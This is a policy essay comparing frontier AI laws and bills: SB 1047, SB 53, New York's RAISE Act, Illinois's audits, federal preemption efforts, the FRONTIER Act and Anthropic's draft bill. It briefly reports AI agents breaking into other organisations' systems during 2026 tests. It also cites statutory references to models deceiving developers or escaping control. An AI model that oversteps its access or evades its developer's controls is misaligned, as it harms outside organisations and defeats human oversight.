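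Read literally, the ban also applied to companies that did no business in California, whereas a farmer who ignored the pork rule could still sell pork in Ohio. *Ross* left room for a challenge to a state law that directly regulates people with no connection to the state. But a court probably would have read a territorial limit into the bill, so the constitutional challenge might have narrowed SB 1047 but probably would not have defeated it.

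No court seems to have applied *Ross* to a state law on AI development. xAI included an interstate commerce claim in its 2026 suit against Colorado, but the state replaced its act before a judge ruled.

### How the state frontier laws differ

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, so the prediction can now be checked. John Bailey compares them in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He thinks required transparency is the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations and together form "a coherent compliance regime". The center thinks the states aligned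 them deliberately.

The state laws differ in places. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which California does not, and Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a narrower Connecticut law about internal risk reports and whistleblowers. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York gives it 72 hours. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and undergoing the Illinois audit breaks no California rule. None of these differences would force a developer to break one state's law to obey another's.

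Legislators have also tried to reduce the overlap with any future federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), each of the three laws lets a developer meet certain state duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. In California and New York this covers only incident reports, and in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits. State officials decide which federal standards qualify, so a developer can't rely on this option until they have done so.

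This evidence weakens the forecast of fifty clashing regimes, but less than it seems to, because the three states converged on laws that require documents and reports, which are easy to align. Had several states copied SB 1047's duty of reasonable care word for word, a California judge and a New York judge could still have reached opposite conclusions about the same tests. Supporters could answer that ordinary negligence law already varies this way and carmakers still sell the same car in all fifty states, but carmakers have had a century of cases to learn from. Later laws may also diverge more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international approaches through June 2026, found agreement on the broad outline and disagreement over key definitions and scope.

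Totals that include all AI bills make the patchwork look much bigger. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions". Most bills fail, and many of those that pass only fund research or set up a task force. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* relied on a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which favours state action. The institute found 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

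Companies can point to possible conflicts among laws on particular uses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports an example from Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to verify them. A company might be able to check an age and then delete the evidence, but this conflict is closer to the mudguard example than anything in the frontier laws. Chatbot laws are also spreading quickly. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and fourteen passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

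Most opponents of SB 1047 wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI, and Kwon encouraged states to do so in the same letter that warned of a patchwork. But the patchwork objection applies more strongly to laws on uses, which vary more than the frontier laws and also cover small companies. The heaviest duties in the frontier laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers in three states.

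Another objection would apply even if the states' laws agreed. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told a congressional hearing called *AI at a Crossroads* that a few large states could in effect set policy for the whole country. A developer can limit its costs by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but then people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out. The Civitas Institute likewise argued that mistakes in one state's rules on development would deprive people in other states of useful products. This is a fair objection to California's power, but without a federal law, the alternative is that Californians live with whatever risks developers in other states choose to take.

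### The attempts to stop states from regulating

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar the states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of its budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas offered exceptions for laws on children and online privacy, but the compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to DC Journal. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz voted with the majority once the compromise had failed.

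Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated with Cruz, gave a reason much like Wiener's. She wanted federal laws on children's safety and privacy in place before Congress blocked the states, and the Cato Institute quoted her as saying that Congress had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology". The moratorium would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place, whereas OpenAI had asked in 2024 for a federal framework to replace them.

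House Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn but dropped the idea. On November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in a post that the R Street Institute (2025) quoted with approval.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right about the basic rule, because an executive order directs federal agencies and does not bind states. Only Congress, or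 an agency using power that Congress gave it, can displace a state law.

The order has had modest results in court. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. The Justice Department had in fact joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, but it argued that the act violated equal protection and made no claim about a patchwork. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides acts like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Butler's group also disputed the commission's power to do this.

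The White House had more effect through direct pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had worked for Google, introduced HB 286, a transparency bill for frontier developers that used California's threshold of 10^26 operations and also required child protection plans for widely used chatbots. On February 12, 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

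Only California and New York had frontier laws when the White House opposed Utah's bill. The bill resembled those laws in most respects, so its differences from them can hardly explain the strength of the opposition. The administration may have objected to adding a third enforcer, but calling the bill unfixable suggests that it would not have accepted even an exact match of California's law. Fiefia, who plans to bring the bill back, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

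On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Large developers would have had to publish federal safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards, so the sponsors evidently didn't share Kwon's doubts about state enforcement.

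The draft displaced state frontier laws, which are the most alike, but exempted laws on the use of AI, which provide the clearest examples of conflict. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would leave much of the patchwork intact. It would still have replaced three regulators' paperwork with one set of rules for the largest developers. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but he thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he explains why he wanted Congress to fix it.

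Fiefia was one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to "weaponize" it in court against other state measures. Their fear is reasonable because it isn't always clear whether a rule concerns development or use. For example, a law against chatbots that encourage self-harm regulates a product, but complying may require a company to change how it trains the model.

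Fiefia also thought the freeze was too long, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years before the draft appeared, GPT-4 had been out for three months. In the same discussion, he said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Kwon had proposed a similar division in 2024. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, told Capitol News Illinois that he too would prefer one strong federal law on catastrophic risk to fifty state laws, but that federal inaction had left the states "no choice". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Trahan moved toward his position in November, when she proposed that the FRONTIER Act, the bill developed from her draft, let more protective state laws stand. Companies would then have a national minimum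 but could still face stricter rules in some states.

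## The state laws that passed without a duty of care

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws without SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. If that duty was opponents' main objection, their opposition should have fallen once it was gone. This test is rough, because legislators dropped several other requirements at the same time, but the record of who asked for what in the negotiations is fairly good.

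### What Newsom's experts recommended

The group that Newsom convened on the day of the veto circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17. The report took no position on any bill and described its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that developers know most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and help outsiders check it.

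Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The group thought legislators could get such an analysis without waiting for a disaster. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode, and it counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. It also reported that the evidence on weapons had grown in the three months since its draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and OpenAI expected its models soon to be able to help novices create known biological threats. Supporters of SB 1047 could read this as the case for the bill. But the group also advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people already face from existing technology such as search engines.

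Disclosure was poor in 2024. On an index of 14 major developers, the average score was 34 percent for openness about training data, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for effects after release. The group compared this with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers had projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. Because companies can distort what they disclose, the group wanted independent evaluation as well. It suggested legal protection for outside researchers, whom developers could ban under their terms of service, and for employees who report breaches of company safety policy that break no law. It also proposed an incident-reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

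The group defended computing power as an imperfect but workable measure for thresholds. It noted that developers were getting better results by using more computing power when a model runs, which a threshold based on training does not count. The state should therefore be able to change the measure as well as the number, the group said. It advised against choosing which companies to cover by their overall size, because small ones such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

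None of the group's eight principles was a duty of care. The group came closest when it discussed lawsuits. It expected companies with published and verified safety practices to face less legal exposure, and those with "suspect safety practices" to face more. That expectation relies on courts continuing to apply ordinary negligence law to developers. The group left open whether the legislature should add to that law.

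### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and in July he added disclosure rules based on the group's work. Newsom signed it on September 29. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must have used or planned to use that much computing itself, so a start-up that lightly modifies someone else's model is not covered. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

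| | SB 1047, enrolled version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety plan | Had to contain protections that would meet the duty of care | Must describe the developer's own approach, and the developer must follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
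| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Use inside the company | Same duties as release | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | None |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

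In SB 53, the duty of care appears only in the legislature's findings, which have no legal force of their own. There the legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

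Larkfield, the invented developer, followed an honest plan built on cheap biology tests. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over those tests even before an attack. Under SB 53, Larkfield has done nothing wrong if its plan covers the required topics, though it would have violated SB 53 if it had promised better tests and skipped them. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its promises but not for promising too little, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises modest.

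A developer can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI has said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, which would be lawful under SB 53.

The law has two less obvious gaps. The $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded newcomer with little revenue must publish a basic report and disclose incidents but faces no such fine if it fails to. The law also defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

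The same definition would probably not have covered most of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in the summer of 2026, when they broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state would have had to argue that the agents had deceived their developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

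SB 53 does include some provisions that SB 1047 lacked. It prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates on what the company has done. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

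### What opponents got after the duty was gone

SB 53 contained no duty of care and no release ban in July 2025, yet bargaining continued for another two months. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July version required yearly outside audits but postponed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. It counted any theft of model weights as an incident, even if no one was hurt. A company that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons, a far milder requirement than a ban on release.

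All three provisions were gone by September. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers without them;
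- moved companies' assessments of their internal use of models from public to confidential reports.

One change went the other way and lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The industry's opposition therefore went beyond the duty of care. Opponents objected to audits even when an auditor would have checked a company only against its own published plan. This weakens one of the better arguments from 2024, that auditors could not sensibly judge "reasonable care" under rules nobody had written, because the July audits would not have required them to judge it.

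Many business groups still opposed the final bill, though less strongly. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had asked for a veto of SB 1047 in 2024, opposed the 2025 bill only unless the legislature amended it further, as did TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In a joint letter, the three groups thanked Wiener for his improvements. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed outright.

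The joint letter shows which complaints had depended on the duty of care. Its signatories did not mention jail, kill switches or the meaning of "reasonable care". They did repeat that the law should be based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and quoted the working group's warning against company-wide thresholds. They used the group's report fairly, because the legislature had departed from its advice on thresholds, as it had when it dropped the outside audits. But legislators had added the revenue test to spare smaller firms, whose burdens had been a leading argument against SB 1047. The letter also overstated the departure by describing SB 53 as applying only above $500 million in revenue, when smaller frontier developers had some duties too.

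The signatories again wanted a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They called the $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. This time they objected to vagueness in the whistleblower section, where they thought the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective.

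### What the companies said about SB 53

Of the five companies most prominent in the SB 1047 dispute, only Anthropic registered a position with the committee, and it supported the bill. In its letter, it favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading laboratories already did. It also warned that without a law, competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes.

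SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan and penalizes them for ignoring it. Anthropic had asked for more the year before, when it also wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes that their inadequate plans had helped to cause. Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 was not perfect.

OpenAI did not ask for a veto this time, but in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had joined the European code of practice or agreed to safety testing with the federal government. The law partly met OpenAI's request, since it can accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports, and after Newsom signed it the company welcomed its path towards consistency with federal rules. Meta called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation, a month after setting up a California political fund to support candidates who favoured lighter rules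 on AI. Google seems to have made no comparable statement and to have left the matter to trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, of which it is a member.

Andreessen Horowitz's position changed the least. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, granted that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. He thought this would entrench the largest firms and that other states would follow with their own rules. The firm had made the same two arguments against SB 1047, and neither depended on the duty of care.

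There are reasons to discount the companies' warmer statements somewhat. OpenAI and Meta made theirs after Newsom had signed, when attacking the law would have gained them little. Most of the large developers had also published safety frameworks by then, so SB 53 required less new work from them than the same text would have in 2024. Support in the legislature had changed little. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and had approved the final SB 1047 by 29 to 9.

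### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a better test in one respect, because its legislature passed a release ban after California's veto. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, cleared both houses in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical ..." (quoted in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). This wording is close to SB 1047's.

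| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Harm the law is concerned with | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| How it picks out large developers | By computing | By revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
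| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted a "tsunami" of lobbying like the one against SB 1047. It also explained that a New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill's wording in exchange for signing it, which Governor Kathy Hochul did. According to City & State New York (2025), she opened the talks with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, and the legislators won only a handful of stronger terms. The 72-hour reporting deadline stayed, and a new state office is to receive the reports.

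A person familiar with the talks told Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) that Hochul's version removed the release ban and a requirement for detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm. Independent audits were also dropped, though accounts differ on when. Cooley lists them among the amendment's cuts, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places them in the bill as introduced and adds that legislators had removed the whistleblower protections at an earlier stage.

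Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would immediately amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that the agreed changes were not yet part of the enacted text. For about three months, the enacted law therefore contained a release ban that the governor and the sponsors had agreed to delete. The Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

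Industry groups had resisted the act, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported, but it was Governor Hochul who removed the release ban. By starting from California's text, she also addressed the complaint about conflicting state laws, a week after President Trump's executive order against such laws. Worry about conflicting laws may therefore have done more to remove the ban than any argument about the ban itself. Hochul also addressed an older objection, about models modified by other companies. A developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified is allowed to describe the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's business groups had sought stronger protection on this point without success.

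The companies' reactions followed the bill's text fairly closely. In June 2025, with the ban still in the bill, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the company had no official position but worried about the bill's breadth and its effect on smaller firms. Gounardes replied that he had written the bill to exclude smaller firms. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it a stupid bill that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. In November, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose Bores in his campaign for Congress. When Hochul signed the softened version, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and asked for a federal law. Meta and Google seem to have stayed out of the public argument.

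### Audits return in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires published plans and incident reports like the other two laws, but adds a yearly audit starting in 2028, two years earlier than the date California considered and then abandoned.

An auditor under a law of this kind mainly checks a developer against the developer's own documents. This is far easier than an audit under SB 1047 would have been, but a clean result is less reassuring, because the auditor could truthfully certify that Larkfield had done everything it promised even if those promises were inadequate.

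In September 2026 California returned to the question of who checks AI developers, with two measures that began in 2025. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, started as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, started as a more ambitious plan in which the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would gain a defence if an injured person sued.

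In that first form, SB 813 would have offered developers relief from victims' claims in return for outside scrutiny, whereas SB 1047 would have left those claims alone and added a duty owed to the state. SB 813's offer would appeal to a company worried about what a jury might consider reasonable. But developers would choose their certifier, so certifiers who wanted customers would have a reason to be lenient, and an injured person could go uncompensated because of a bad certificate.

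### What supporters say was lost

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly backed the weaker laws but acknowledged that they did less than SB 1047 would have. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, urged Newsom to sign SB 53 while complaining that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP that legislators should treat the California and New York laws as "the starting point, not the finish line". According to the New York Law Journal (2025), New York's law went no further in substance than California's.

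Safety advocates most expect to win back the outside audit requirement. The working group had argued for independent assessment at length, and MultiState expects advocates to press for it in both states. The release ban seems less likely to return, since Newsom vetoed one version and Hochul negotiated away another.

Under SB 53, a developer's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights, so a person injured through a developer's carelessness can still sue for negligence. The documents the law requires may help, because a plaintiff's lawyer can compare what each large developer promised with what its rivals promised and ask a jury whether the difference was reasonable. The state has no negligence claim of its own, and an injured person can sue only after the harm has happened.

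## How companies responded to proposals for a federal duty of care

In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that AI safety rules should come from the federal government, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. Two years later, members of Congress were working on duties much like SB 1047's, including a federal duty of care. Opponents who had objected mainly to regulation by a state now had good reason to support the federal duties.

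### The duty of care in the Senate talks

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Two Senate aides described to Reuters a "duty of care" that would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

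A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, and could have sent government auditors to test their products. The plan went further than SB 1047 because developers would have had to show an official that they were careful. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a developer had been careless. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The vagueness objection of 2024 therefore applied even more strongly to the Senate plan, since SB 1047 had at least listed four things for a court to consider.

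The bill's text was still unpublished on September 14, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters got the details from aides and a lobbyist it did not name, and the senators said less in public. Cruz wrote that he wanted to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar said developers should have to work with government experts to test their models. Neither mentioned a duty of care. Because only news reports had described the duty, companies could easily avoid taking a position on it.

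On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go and concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). President Trump had meanwhile said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign the bill.

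### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and its test for safety

Obernolte and Trahan took the safety provisions out of their June discussion draft and introduced them in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

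| Developer | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

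These tiers partly address the complaint that SB 1047 treated new challengers the same as Google. A company that had spent $1 billion but had almost no customers would have only the lightest duties. However, it would lose this relief sooner than under California's SB 53, because the revenue limit is $50 million instead of $500 million.

Under this bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 might miss cheap but dangerous models applies more to this bill, because SB 1047 would have let an agency adjust the computing thresholds in either direction.

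The bill contains no general duty of reasonable care. The nearest equivalent is the standard that evaluators would apply to the largest developers. A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

The FRONTIER Act's test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it can give a different answer. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes the Act's test. Now suppose the developer skipped a $100 million safeguard that would have halved the chance of disaster. The safeguard would have prevented $5 billion of expected damage, fifty times its cost, so the developer would be negligent under Hand's formula. Under the Act, read literally, the model still passes,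 because its benefits outweigh the risk even though part of that risk was unnecessary.

Failing the evaluator's test would not in itself break the law either. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator would then have a week to say whether that was enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as refusing access or not responding, but it does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation. The Under Secretary could close some of this gap with the minimum requirements for safety frameworks that the bill calls for.

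Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensing private evaluators, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Senate's duty of care would have been one such way.

### Stopping a model, and Section 9(b)

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes itself, or escape control.

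The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger was too urgent to give one. The order would last up to 45 days, during which the developer could ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department but could go to court only with a constitutional claim. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

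Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The fear of jail that the founders had in 2024 therefore has more basis in this bill than it had in the enrolled SB 1047. But the crime would be defying a government order, so a founder still could not go to prison for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model.

An order would have little effect on published weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, but normally not a stranger running a downloaded copy. SB 1047's shutdown requirement had the same limit.

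Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the provision's targets. States could still apply general laws, including ordinary negligence law, regulate how people use AI, and protect children from it.

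Section 9(b) does not mention a duty of care or a ban on dangerous releases. Read literally, it would displace the disclosure laws that states passed after SB 1047 failed, but states could still enact SB 1047's central duty. A court might well read it more broadly, because the exception for state rules on deployment applies only if those rules impose no obligations on how developers build or release models.

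The sponsors presented the bill partly as a solution to conflicting state laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) said the bill would create a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork". On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. The full text was still unreleased at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

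*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

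These figures are the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

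| | Senate talks, as reported | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Yes | No | None reported |
| Who could stop a model | The government, in a way still under negotiation | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a judge would be involved | If the company challenged the decision | Normally after a final order | Before any suspension |
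| Outside checks | Government auditors | Licensed private evaluators | Registered private evaluators |
| State laws it would override | Those on certain catastrophic risks | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Transparency, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic's draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to act, and only through a court. The company had a recent reason to want a judge involved, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had wanted several federal bodies to manage catastrophic risks.

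Safety advocates disliked the draft. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He objected that it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that it made a model much harder to stop. Charlie Bullock thought that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, but he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, was "viscerally angry".

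Bullock's point about auditors is the strongest of these. If the evaluator is the government's main source of information about a model, and the developer can choose a lenient one, the judge may never hear about the danger. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk by letting the Under Secretary revoke the licence of an evaluator whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, though evaluators would still depend on developers for business.

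Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and criticised in thezvi. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody did. He compared the power to the urgent procedures in workplace safety law.

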